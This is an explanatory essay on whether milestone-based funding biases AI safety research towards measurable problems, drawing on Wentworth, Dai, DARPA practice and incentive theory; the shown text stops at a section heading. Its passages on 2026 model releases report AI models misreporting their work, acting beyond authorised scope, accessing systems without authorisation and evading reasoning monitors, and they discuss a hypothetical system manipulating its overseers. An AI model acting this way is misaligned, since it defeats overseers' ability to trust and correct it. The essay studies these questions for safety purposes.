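# Measurable milestones and streetlight bias in AI safety funding

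## What research milestones are and what streetlight bias means

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems, including systems more capable than today's, from causing serious harm. Charitable foundations, governments and AI companies pay for most of it. They have to choose between projects before anyone knows what the projects will find, and later decide whether the money is achieving anything. To make the later decision, many funders ask for milestones. A milestone is a result that researchers promise to reach by a set date, with a test of whether they reached it. Payment, or whether the project continues, may depend on the test.

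Some safety problems suit milestone-based funding far better than others. A team that hardens a model against known attacks can report a falling failure rate every month, but a team trying to define "safe" for a machine smarter than its makers usually has no comparable measure to report. If funders prefer the hardening work only because its progress is easier to measure, the field will drift towards whatever it can measure. Critics call this drift streetlight bias. Defenders of milestones answer that milestones keep researchers honest and productive. Others would reserve part of the budget for work that doesn't have to show measurable progress.

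### How funding by milestones works

The best-known version comes from DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which pays for risky technology on behalf of the Pentagon. Its staff put every proposed programme through eight questions that bear the name of George Heilmeier, an engineer who did early work on liquid crystal displays and directed the agency in the mid-1970s. In paraphrase, the Heilmeier questions in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* run as follows:

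1. What is the project meant to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it now, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new about the approach, and why should it work?
4. Who would care, and what would success change?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. What are the midterm and final "exams" of success?

Milestones come from the eighth question. An applicant can answer most of the other questions with a persuasive story, but an outsider can mark an exam while the project is still running.

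Heilmeier described the origin of the list in an interview for DARPA (2007). Some earlier directors had stopped reading the orders that release the agency's money, but he read every one and sent back comments. His staff also criticised one another's projects, and these arguments led to a standing set of questions. His version was more military than the current one. It included questions about what difference success would make to national security and whether the applicant had a plan for reducing the risks. Heilmeier could not remember how many projects had passed this review, and thought it better to ask how many had changed because of it. Other agencies have since adopted the list. ARPA-H (2024), the US government's health research counterpart to DARPA, adds more questions, including one about equitable access.

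AI researchers objected early. By Heilmeier's account, they told him that their job was to do basic research and his was to get them the money. He replied that they wrote no reports he could use to judge their progress. He gave them practical problems, such as recognising a Morse operator by his touch on the key and automating the reading of sonar traces, while the agency kept funding basic research. Heilmeier thought both sides were better for it, though he was judging his own policy thirty years later. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's computing office, was much less happy at the time. In *Easter Message* (1975), he warned his contractors that the agency's leadership was devaluing basic research and no longer wanted to give AI open-ended funding. He also conceded that most people, when asked what more than $50 million of AI research had done for national defence, said "nothing" or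 that they didn't know.

That quarrel mixed two demands, that researchers show progress and that some military customer want the result. Only the first is essential to milestones. A foundation that funds AI safety may want tests of progress even if it has no customer in mind.

Once a funder accepts a proposal, the exams become a schedule. Each entry gives a result, a date and a test, and often a payment. For example, DARPA (2025) includes a template for a "Schedule of Milestones and Payments" in its contracting guidance for small firms. Some of the dates are go/no-go gates, when the funder decides whether to continue or end the project based on its milestones. According to Granted AI's *Writing DARPA BAA Proposals*, a commercial guide for applicants, most DARPA awards last three to five years, often in phases with a gate between them.

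Larry Jackel, who managed robotics programmes at DARPA, says in *Program Management at DARPA* that managers set clear goals and schedules, and that research teams had to meet the milestones for a programme to continue. He helped plan the tests and went to the mountains and the desert to run them. But he also says that programmes very rarely go as their manager expects and that managers have to alter them along the way, so the schedules are less rigid than they look and the milestones leave much to the manager's judgement.

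An ordinary academic grant, of the sort that the US National Science Foundation gives, works differently from the start. University professors review the proposals, whereas at DARPA a handful of government employees under the programme manager ranked Jackel's. After the award, the academic grantee mostly works without direction. She files reports, she can usually follow a surprising result somewhere new, and the money seldom stops because an experiment failed. Her peers judge the record when she applies again. At DARPA the record counts for less. The National Research Council's *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005) describes programmes that generally stop at their planned end, with any successor in the same area a fresh decision on which earlier investment has no influence. Roughly, then, an academic grantee answers for what she has done, and a researcher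 on milestones also answers for a forecast. (ARIA, a British agency on DARPA's pattern, has milestone rules of its own.)

Basic researchers dislike the forecast. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, a history of the agency's computing office, describes a proposal from this period that its sponsors had to restructure completely to include milestones. Les Earnest, who had helped run Stanford's AI laboratory, objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries."

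### Streetlight bias

Streetlight bias is named after an old joke. A policeman finds a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight and asks whether he dropped them there. The drunk says he lost them in the park but is looking here because the light is better.

An ethnographer writing in The New Republic's *Big Data's Streetlight Effect* defines the effect as the tendency of researchers "to study what is easy to study", and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has turned the same picture on AI safety. For a dispute about funding the ethnographer's definition is too loose, because an easy problem is sometimes the right one to study. Streetlight bias in the strict sense is choosing a problem because progress on it is easy to see, and not because solving it matters most. It needs three things:

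- a choice between at least two problems;
- a difference in how visible progress on them would be;
- a choice that follows the visibility instead of the value, so that the funder would have picked the other, more valuable problem had progress on both been equally easy to see.

An example with invented figures shows why the last condition matters. Suppose solving problem A is worth 10 units and solving problem B is worth 40, and the same grant has a 60% chance of solving A or a 20% chance of solving B. The expected values are 6 and 8, so a funder who picks A because its progress is easier to measure loses 2 units to streetlight bias. If B's chance is only 10%, its expected value falls to 4. A is then the better choice, and picking it isn't streetlight bias, even though its progress is easier to measure. Similarly, the drunk is right to search under the lamp if he dropped his keys there, and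 it's a sensible place to start if he has no idea where he dropped them.

So a count of grants cannot establish the bias. We would also need to know how valuable the rejected problems were and why the funder rejected them, and both are hard to find out for conceptual problems. Visible progress can also add value, because researchers who see their mistakes quickly can correct them. That benefit belongs in the 60%, and a funder who counts it there is still choosing by value.

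Economists have some evidence that existing data can misdirect a search. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) studied how scientists look for the genetic causes of disease. To separate cause from coincidence, they used the fact that some human genes overlap with those of laboratory mice, which makes them cheaper to study, so data on them accumulates first. Diseases with early evidence of a promising genetic target were 16 percentage points less likely to yield a breakthrough than diseases where early efforts had failed. Competition between researchers weakened the effect but did not remove it. The study examined the effect of existing data about where a payoff lay, not of a funder's demand for scored progress, so the result applies to milestones only by analogy.

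People often confuse streetlight bias with Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recounts that central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets, and that in most cases the link between the chosen measure and inflation then broke down. In Marilyn Strathern's popular 1997 wording, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks, where a score tracks the underlying ability until developers start to optimise for the score.

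Streetlight bias affects which problem people choose to work on, whereas Goodhart's law applies to how they measure progress after they have chosen. Streetlight bias can therefore occur even when the measure is good. If a test of a model's resistance to attack were perfect and no developer could game it, Goodhart's law would not apply. But the test might well make streetlight bias worse, because it would make that problem even more attractive relative to problems that have no test.

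Streetlight bias also differs from risk aversion, which is the avoidance of likely failure even where failure is easy to see. DARPA tells applicants that big rewards mean taking big risks, and under Heilmeier the agency set out to build an aircraft that radar could barely track and to fly it within two years. The project could easily have failed, but everyone would have seen the failure on radar. A funder can be eager to make bets like that and still refuse any work whose progress it can't observe. Conversely, a cautious foundation may fund a survey of philosophical arguments, which its writer will certainly finish but whose contribution nobody can score. In the invented example, a risk-averse funder turns down B because of its 20% chance, while a funder with streetlight bias turns it down because nobody could see the work advance.

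### Legible problems and conceptual research

Writers on AI safety often describe the difference in visibility as one of legibility, following Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers find it obvious or can understand it, and are therefore unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while it remains unsolved. Illegible problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai was mainly concerned with release decisions, but he added that problems illegible to leaders are probably also illegible to researchers and funders, and therefore neglected.

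For funding purposes, a legible problem is one where outsiders such as funders, executives and officials can readily see both its importance and the progress made on it. An illegible problem is the opposite. Outsiders can also see a problem's importance without seeing progress. One reader objected to Dai that leaders already understand the problem of aligning AI with human aims but ignore it because of money and rivalry. A funder might likewise agree that a problem is grave but not know whether last year's grant led to any progress on it.

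Another reader gave resistance to jailbreaks as an example of a legible problem. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Dai's own list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, gives examples of less legible problems, including the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research. Dai treats legibility as a spectrum and reports that some of his problems have become more legible over the years.

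Much of the work on illegible problems is conceptual research, which looks for the right definitions, questions and arguments and has no agreed test of progress yet. Its opposite is scorable work, whose progress anyone can check using a measurement agreed in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, is a fair example of conceptual research. Following Manheim and Garrabrant, it describes at least four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which most people treat as a single phenomenon. One looks fairly easy to correct with ordinary statistics. Another involves a sharp change in behaviour as a system grows more powerful, often with little warning. Readers may disagree about whether this distinction matters for how to build AI, and there is no score to settle the disagreement.

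### Two safety projects, each with a milestone

Take a robustness team that wants to raise a model's resistance to a fixed set of attacks. Its twelve-month milestone almost writes itself (the figures are only illustrative):

> By month 12, the model gives a forbidden answer to at most 5% of a fixed set of 500 jailbreak prompts, down from 40% at the start, and refuses at most 2% of 1,000 harmless requests. An outside laboratory runs the test.

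The limit on refusals stops the team from passing with a model that refuses everything. The funder can also add a gate, ending the project if the failure rate is still above 25% at month six. A known weakness of the milestone is that a model can learn to resist those 500 prompts and no others. This is an example of Goodhart's law, but everyone involved can still agree on whether the team passed.

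Now take a team that wants to work out what it would mean for a system more capable than its overseers to be correctable. Researchers call the property corrigibility: people can change the system or shut it down, and it does not resist or work around them. This project is not more valuable just because it is harder to score. If a company is about to release a model that any teenager can jailbreak, the robustness work may be the better buy. But suppose a funder wants the correctability work and asks for a milestone. A serious attempt might read:

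> By month 12, the team has published a definition of correctability that correctly classifies ten agreed test cases, and has proved that at least one possible system satisfies it. Three outside critics have also spent a month looking for a counterexample and found none.

This milestone has a date and what looks like a test, but every part of the test has problems, starting with the agreed cases. A system might always obey an order to shut down, but also shape its overseers' beliefs so that they never see a reason to give the order. People who have thought hard about the question may disagree about whether that system is correctable. Settling such cases is a large part of what the funder is paying for, so the parties cannot agree on the answers before the research is done.

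The proof is easier to get because a team under pressure can choose a definition so weak that a trivial system meets it. A month without counterexamples may mean that the definition is good, or only that the critics were tired or shared the team's blind spots. If a system is more capable than its overseers, nobody can rely on running it and watching, because the overseers may not recognise what they see.

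The milestone also counts some useful results as failures. The most useful thing the team could learn in a year might be that no single definition covers all ten cases, or that "correctable" combines several properties that need separate treatment. Either finding would redirect later work, but the team would still miss the milestone. The robustness team doesn't have this problem, because everyone would agree that a failure rate stuck at 30% is bad news.

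A funder who insists on a deadline can ask for output instead, such as three papers and a workshop by month twelve. The team will probably deliver them, but it could do so without getting any closer to knowing what correctability is.

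## The case that milestones draw money away from hard conceptual problems

If a correctability team delivers its three papers and its workshop without learning what correctability is, the funder has made one disappointing grant. But some alignment researchers think most of their field works this way. If they are right, a funder who adds milestones rewards a kind of work the field already overproduces.

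### Wentworth's post-mortem

John Wentworth's post-mortem *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) makes the complaint most bluntly. Wentworth had hoped that alignment research would settle on shared problems and methods and then speed up, but he wrote that this hope was basically dead. In his view, the large majority of safety researchers and activists work on easy problems rather than the ones that plausibly stand between humanity and survival.

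He explains this mainly by selection, which he illustrates with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even where people can't check the answer. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realises she can't make progress on it, and moves to governance work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. He gets some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and his funders keep paying. Anyone can see that Bob has made progress on something, though it is very hard to measure how much he has done for humanity's survival. If the same thing happens with a few hundred newcomers, most of the field ends up doing work like Bob's.

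Nobody in this story behaves badly. Alice is correct that she has no traction, and Wentworth says that funders who notice her lack of output and stop funding her are correct too. He also grants that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on, since the selection story doesn't show otherwise. So selection by visible output is streetlight bias in the strict sense only if Bob's problem is also the less valuable one to fund.

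Selection works on people who have already tried a problem. Wentworth thinks many never get that far, and gives the example of Carol, who starts where Alice did. She notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on. In extreme cases nobody could then tell that anything was wrong, so there would be no errors to learn from and no feedback to train on. She briefly wonders whether one could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all, which Wentworth considers her first thought about the real difficulty. But within seconds she sees no way to make progress and turns back by reflex to something easier. She may justify this afterwards by adding an assumption that removes the difficulty, calling the easier problem a useful step, or hoping that near-term AI systems will solve the hard version. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she just doesn't ask whether her work helps,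 because the people around her act as though it does.

Wentworth's post offers an explanation for why the field is like this, but doesn't argue that it is. He says he will mostly take that claim "as given" and refers readers who disagree to other posts for the object-level arguments. He also admits that he is speculating about what goes on in other researchers' heads, and that they would call his account unfair.

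Of the two halves of the explanation, selection deserves more confidence. It requires only that researchers and funders respond to visible results, which is hard to doubt. The flinch is much harder to test. Wentworth expects people who flinch to find a new justification whenever an old one fails, but a researcher with good reasons for starting on an easier problem would also have a justification ready. Leaving the hardest questions to better AI systems later may be an excuse, but some people chose that strategy after thinking about it.

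### Dai's argument about legible problems

If Wentworth is right, Bob's work is wasted. Wei Dai's November 2025 argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* implies something worse, that such work may do harm. Taken apart, it runs like this:

1. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow deployment while a legible problem looks unsolved, but may well go ahead while an illegible one remains open.
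2. Solving a legible problem therefore brings forward the day when someone deploys a dangerously capable system, and leaves less time for the illegible problems.
3. So, for anyone mainly worried about human extinction, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value. Work on illegible ones has no such drawback and is worth much more, if other things such as tractability are equal.

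Dai adds that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it because, by the first premise, leaders who see the problem will wait for a solution. He ranks making problems legible above working on illegible problems directly, because a solution to a problem that no decision-maker recognises may never be used in a deployed system.

Solving a legible problem could do more harm than good if it hastens deployment enough. In the earlier invented example, solving A (easy to see) is worth 10 units and solving B (hard to see) is worth 40. Suppose that solving A hastens deployment and so cuts the chance that anyone solves B in time by 10 percentage points. The expected loss is 4 units, so solving A still yields a net gain of 6. At 25 points the loss cancels the gain, and above that the world would be better off with A unsolved. Dai gives no estimate of this effect, which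 depends on how long leaders would have waited to deploy if A had remained unsolved.

Dai anticipated the reply that a legible problem can be a prerequisite for a less legible one, and credited this argument to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. For example, training today's models to follow human feedback might build the knowledge and skills needed to align much stronger ones. Dai responded by asking whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

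One reader objected to the condition that problems be equally tractable. In practice, problems tend to become tractable at about the time they become legible, because researchers can then demonstrate them in real systems and try fixes. The best time to work on a problem might therefore be just when Dai would have people leave it. Dai did write that once someone has made a problem legible, organisations that care about extinction should try to change direction instead of following their momentum. Another reader replied that problems usually become legible gradually, and that working on a half-legible problem is a good way to make it more legible.

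The most common objection was to the first premise. One reader pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Others expected leaders to deploy even a system with a known and serious chance of catastrophe. Dai replied that the argument still holds if "legible" problems are replaced with problems that are likely to hold up deployment. That change is logically sound, but it gives a funder less guidance, because someone then has to predict which problems those are.

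### A test of the first premise in September 2026

One test case is OpenAI's decision on 28 September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. The company had been aiming for an October launch. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In internal alignment tests, the model wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done, continued tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools even where that might be unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*.

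As Dai's first premise predicts, tests made a problem visible to OpenAI's leaders, who held the model back. But Mint calls the decision a rare case, and the tests were not the only pressure on OpenAI that week. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company had just paused training of its most advanced models after its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. Its chief executive was calling for an industry slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the same test results would have stopped a release without those other pressures.

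The releases before and after it point the other way. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September even though the model's own system card recorded a substantial decline in how well overseers could monitor it through its written reasoning, as InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, nearly two months after OpenAI had scrapped 6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to its system card, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Leaving out obstacles is close to one of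 the faults that had held back 6.1, but it may have been milder in 6.2, so the two decisions needn't be inconsistent.

One stopped release shows that a visible failure can hold up a model, but not that visible failures always do, and the delay was short. If leaving a legible problem unsolved delays a release by eight weeks, then solving it means losing about eight weeks that could have gone to illegible problems. That is far too little to make most robustness work harmful.

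The episode also makes it harder to say which kind of grant Dai's argument favours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which covers the September release, describes a new test informed by the July incident in which the company's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. An older model, running without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. By the end of September, scope had become one of the stated reasons for withholding a model. Building such a test is evaluation tooling, which critics say milestones overfund, but it is also a fair example of making a problem more legible, which Dai ranks above everything else. His argument counts most clearly against further work on problems that leaders already understand and insist on solving, and for work on problems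 that nobody can yet write a test for.

### How a milestone rule would add to the bias

Neither Wentworth nor Dai blames milestones. To turn their arguments into a criticism of funding rules, one has to show that milestones, meaning results that are promised, dated and tested, strengthen the existing selection for visible progress. Milestones could do this at four stages of a grant.

The process begins with what applicants propose. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (Müller, 2026) describes how this happens outside AI safety. Heimo Müller has spent almost four decades in competitive research funding as an applicant, coordinator, evaluator and panel member. Because funders can only judge a description of the research, applicants learn to play down uncertainty, stress feasibility, show preliminary results and specify outcomes. These adaptations are each sensible, but together they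 move the system towards research that "can be credibly promised". A safety researcher choosing between jailbreaks and correctability faces the same pressure, because she can honestly promise a jailbreak failure rate below 5% but can't predict whether she will find a definition of correctability.

Panels then score the proposals. In Müller's experience, they give risky work lower marks on accountability criteria, where a clear deliverable does well and "it is not yet known" does badly, although no policy rejects such work. Panels short of time look at what they can assess quickly. The more specialised the research, the less likely the panel is to include someone who can judge its substance, partly because conflict-of-interest rules exclude the people who know the field best. A milestone greatly helps a reviewer in that position, since she can see that a test exists without knowing whether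 the problem matters.

The effect is easiest to quantify at renewal. In a hypothetical example, a funder starts with 100 grants, half scorable and half conceptual, and reviews each one every year to decide whether to continue it. A scorable grant passes each review 80% of the time and a conceptual one 50% of the time.

| | Scorable grants left | Conceptual grants left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
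| After the first gate | 40 | 25 | 1.6 |
| After the second gate | 32 | 12.5 | 2.6 |
| After the third gate | 25.6 | 6.25 | 4.1 |

After three gates, 51.2% of the scorable grants survive (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 12.5% of the conceptual ones (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The share of conceptual work falls from a half to about a fifth, even though the funder applied the same rule to everyone and never decided to prefer scorable work.

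The result is sensitive to the assumptions. With pass rates of 70% and 60%, the ratio after three gates is only about 1.6. The example also assumes that a team's chance of passing a gate doesn't depend on its earlier results. If instead 80% of the scorable teams and half of the conceptual teams always pass, and the rest always fail, all the losses come at the first gate and the ratio stays at 1.6. Some of the surviving conceptual teams will then have the best ideas, but others will have learned to promise things they are sure to deliver, such as a definition too weak to fail.

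More importantly, the example leaves out why the conceptual grants fail. If half of them miss a gate because their ideas were bad, the gate is working as intended. The loss counts as streetlight bias only when a grant misses the gate for reasons that have little to do with its value, as the correctability team might. Nobody knows what share of failures would fit that description.

The last step affects newcomers. Müller reports that successful proposals become templates over several funding rounds. A student choosing a first project can also see which groups still have money. If the next 100 applicants copied the mix of survivors in the table and faced the same three gates, the final ratio would be about 17 to one. The funder might then truthfully say that it rarely receives a good conceptual proposal.

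Müller argues from experience rather than measurement, and his examples come from European public programmes, which have large consortia and heavy reporting duties. He thinks private foundations can change their methods more easily, and notes that some already fund people on their record, without detailed work plans. Foundations pay for much of AI safety research, and his account may fit the work they fund worst. He calls the problem Goodhart's law, though much of what he describes is closer to streetlight bias.

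### The multitask model

Economists have a formal account of how rewarding one task can damage another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out to explain why many contracts pay a fixed wage, when standard theory implied that employers should tie pay to results wherever they can measure them. Their leading example was the dispute over paying teachers by pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever was on the test.

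In the model a worker divides effort between a measured task 1 and an unmeasured task 2. For present purposes the worker can be a researcher, task 1 a benchmark and task 2 a conceptual question. The funder pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of α₁ per unit of measured performance. The best bonus rate for the funder and the researcher taken together is

> α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

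B₁ and B₂ are the value to the funder of a little more effort on each task. C is the researcher's personal cost of effort. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast the cost of further effort on each task rises, and C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. The tasks compete when C₁₂ is positive, as when both draw on the same working week. In the denominator, r is the researcher's aversion to risk and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement, so a noisier score lowers the optimal bonus.

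The numerator matters more here. It is the value of the benchmark work gained minus the value of the conceptual work lost. Nobody pays for effort on the conceptual question, so the researcher works on it only up to the point where more would start to feel like a burden. Suppose the bonus then draws one more unit of effort into the benchmark. This raises the marginal burden of conceptual effort by C₁₂, so she cuts that effort by C₁₂/C₂₂ to bring the marginal burden back to zero. For each unit increase in the bonus α₁, conceptual effort changes by −C₁₂/(C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²). This change is negative whenever the tasks compete, so a stronger reward for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one.

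Suppose, for illustration, that a unit of benchmark effort is worth 10 to the funder, a unit of conceptual effort is worth 20, and measurement is perfect. If the tasks don't interact, the best bonus rate is 10. If each extra unit of benchmark effort displaces 0.4 units of conceptual effort, the best rate falls to 10 − 8 = 2, and at 0.5 units it is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if the two kinds of effort are interchangeable to the worker and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, any bonus, even one based on an accurate score, draws all the effort into the measured part. The best contract then pays a fixed wage.

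How well do the assumptions fit safety researchers?

- **The tasks compete.** This is plausible for one person's hours, though not always true. Experiments on real models can make conceptual work easier by suggesting what to think about. C₁₂ is then negative, and a reward for the measured task increases the unmeasured one as well.
- **Pay rises in a straight line with the score, over a short period.** The model fits piece rates and commissions best, over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. A gate is a cliff, where the money continues or stops. So the formula may give the right direction for milestones, but not the size of the effect.
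- **The funder knows what each task is worth.** A funder of conceptual research usually doesn't, and may be paying partly to find out.
- **The workforce is fixed.** The model describes how one worker divides her effort. It covers what a grantee does between gates, but not who gets through them.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model doesn't assume that people hate work. It assumes that workers enjoy it up to a limit, and within that limit a worker on a fixed wage is happy to divide her time as her employer prefers. That seems a decent description of many people who went into AI safety because they worry about AI. If a researcher and her funder want exactly the same thing, the best bonus is zero, because any other bonus pulls her away from what they both want.

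Caring about the goal weakens the case for milestones as a motivator, but milestones can still change what a researcher works on. She will do more conceptual work at any given bonus, and the bonus will displace less of it if neglecting it bothers her a lot (a large C₂₂). It will still displace some as long as the tasks compete. A gate also gives her a motive that a selfish worker lacks, because she needs next year's grant to continue the work she believes in. She may well spend the spring on a benchmark so that she can work on a definition in the summer.

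In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other, with stronger rewards only for the first. This supports separating the two kinds of work rather than abolishing milestones. On that reasoning, a funder would be mistaken to put the robustness team and the correctability team under the same rule, or to ask one team to do both jobs and pay it for only one. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described his career as a move away from models narrowly focused on pay for performance, towards ones in which employees have several tasks and firms make extensive use of instruments other than money.

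### Would removing milestones change much?

Removing milestones might not help, because the mechanism Wentworth describes works without them. In Wentworth's story, Alice decides for herself to give up on the hard problems, without a milestone forcing her to. Carol turns away from them within seconds, long before she applies for anything. The funders react to a lack of output, not to a missed target. Wentworth's remedies also have little to do with grant conditions. *The Field of AI Alignment* puts most of the blame on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs. It proposes bringing in people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who in Wentworth's experience do see ways to start on the hard problems, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

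Milestones add to the bias mainly by making reviews more frequent. Suppose the funder in the invented example replaced its yearly gates with a single review after three years, with the same pass rates of 80% and 50%. Surviving robustness teams would then outnumber conceptual teams by 1.6 to one instead of 4.1 to one. The bias would be much smaller but would remain, because whoever decides on renewal would still look at what each team had produced. The pass rates might change too. A conceptual team may have more to show after three undisturbed years, or it may look even worse beside a robustness team with three years of falling failure rates.

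By Wentworth's own account, the usual newcomer gets nowhere on the hard problems, so a funder who turns her down isn't showing streetlight bias. Exempting conceptual work from milestones helps only if the funder can find the people who can make progress on it. Otherwise it may pay another newcomer like Alice for three years to learn that she can't make progress, which Alice worked out in a few months.

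## The case for requiring measurable progress

Alice knew she was stuck, and she left. A more hopeful or less candid researcher might have stayed for all three years and sent her funder encouraging reports, and the funder might never have found out. Defenders of milestones worry about that researcher. They have four arguments, which people tend to run together because all four end with a demand for measurable progress:

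- A funder who can't follow the research needs a check that doesn't rest on the grantee's word.
- A go/no-go gate frees money from projects that are failing.
- Measurement tells researchers when they are wrong. Without it they may build theory that touches nothing.
- Anyone who spends public money owes an account of it to people outside the field.

A funder can accept some of these and reject others, and they don't all support the same rule.

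### What a funder gains from a test

Heilmeier complained that his AI researchers wrote nothing he could use to judge their progress. Many funders of alignment theory have the same problem. They can hire experts to read the work, as the foundation Open Philanthropy did with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but then they have to trust the experts' judgment, and the experts may disagree. A test that anyone can score lets funders judge progress without relying on experts.

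In a hypothetical example, a funder supports ten teams working on conceptual questions. Two are good teams making real progress, and eight are poor teams that are not. After a year all ten report promising progress, and because the good and poor teams write the same report, the funder still gives each team a 20% chance of being good. If the funder adds a test that a good team passes 80% of the time and a poor team 20% of the time, on average 1.6 good teams and 1.6 poor ones pass. A team that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being good.

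The same test can save money. Suppose each team costs $1 million a year for three years. If the funder tests the teams after the first year and stops funding those that fail, it saves $2 million on each of them.

| | Total cost | Good projects finished | Cost per good project |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | $30m | 2 | $15m |
| Gate with the test above | $16.4m | 1.6 | about $10m |
| Gate that good and poor teams each pass 40% of the time | $18m | 0.8 | $22.5m |

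The first gate ends some good work, but it leaves the funder $13.6 million to try new teams. In its strongest form, the second argument is that without a gate, this money goes to stalled projects instead of to people who never got a first grant.

The correctability milestone might be a poor test if passing depends mostly on a team's willingness to pick a weak definition. Making funding depend on it would then be worse than having no such requirement. A funder's need for a check doesn't show that a useful one exists, though a jailbreak failure rate plausibly is one. For correctability, a defender of milestones could still ask the team to write down in advance what would count as failure, and treat a missed milestone as a reason to talk with the team. But the funder would then have to judge the team's explanation, which the test was supposed to avoid.

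### Feedback for researchers

The argument from feedback is that measurement helps researchers tell whether their own work is getting anywhere. Dan Hendrycks, director of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, developed it with Thomas Woodside in 2022. They thought safety researchers should copy what had worked in machine learning, where people turn a distant goal into small empirical problems and score every attempt on them. They cited computer vision as a warning, because very able people spent years treating it as applied mathematics and the large advances came later, from data and computing power. They also thought that theories of deep learning were too fragile to guide much safety work.

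The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* concludes that anyone who wants researchers to take up a neglected problem should first define a metric for it. This is hard because one serious defect may be enough to make a benchmark fail, such as being costly to run, easy to game or only loosely connected to the real problem. Hendrycks and Woodside still thought speculation was useful for identifying problems, and they wanted the field to pursue several directions at once.

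Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, had similar doubts about theory in 2023. He thought nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often from crude tricks, and he expected alignment to go the same way. He was sceptical of abstract work on decision theory and of attempts to solve the problem with mathematical proofs. He also thought the AI companies' plan to improve current techniques step by step was unambitious. He wanted researchers to think hard about which experiments resemble the difficult part of the problem, and then run them. He was asking for work on real systems, which is a weaker requirement than a numerical result within twelve months.

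*Alignment is not solved* (2026), by Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gives a good recent example of useful feedback. His team's main measure is automated auditing. One AI model gets a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make the model being tested misbehave. A third model then judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November. The team also found that one dataset was making Opus 4.5 more aware of being evaluated, which would probably have been hard to discover by argument alone. After they removed the dataset, the final model was both less aware of being evaluated and better behaved.

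Measurement also showed the team where it was failing. It spent a good part of 2025 on fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success, and Leike says it made little progress on the hard ones and doesn't really know why. Without labelled examples, the team might have spent those months believing that the work was going well.

This evidence is open to doubt because Leike is assessing his own employer's models with a metric he calls very imperfect, and his figures stop in 2025. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows that newer models can bring new failures. Leike also accepts that the method relies on people being able to read what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

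Even if feedback is as valuable as Leike's case suggests, the argument supports measuring progress, but not necessarily making funding depend on the results. A team learns just as much from an audit when the score doesn't affect its funding for the next year. It may learn more, because nobody has a reason to choose an easy audit. A funder persuaded only by this argument could pay for measurement and ask to see the results without tying the grant to them.

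### Public money

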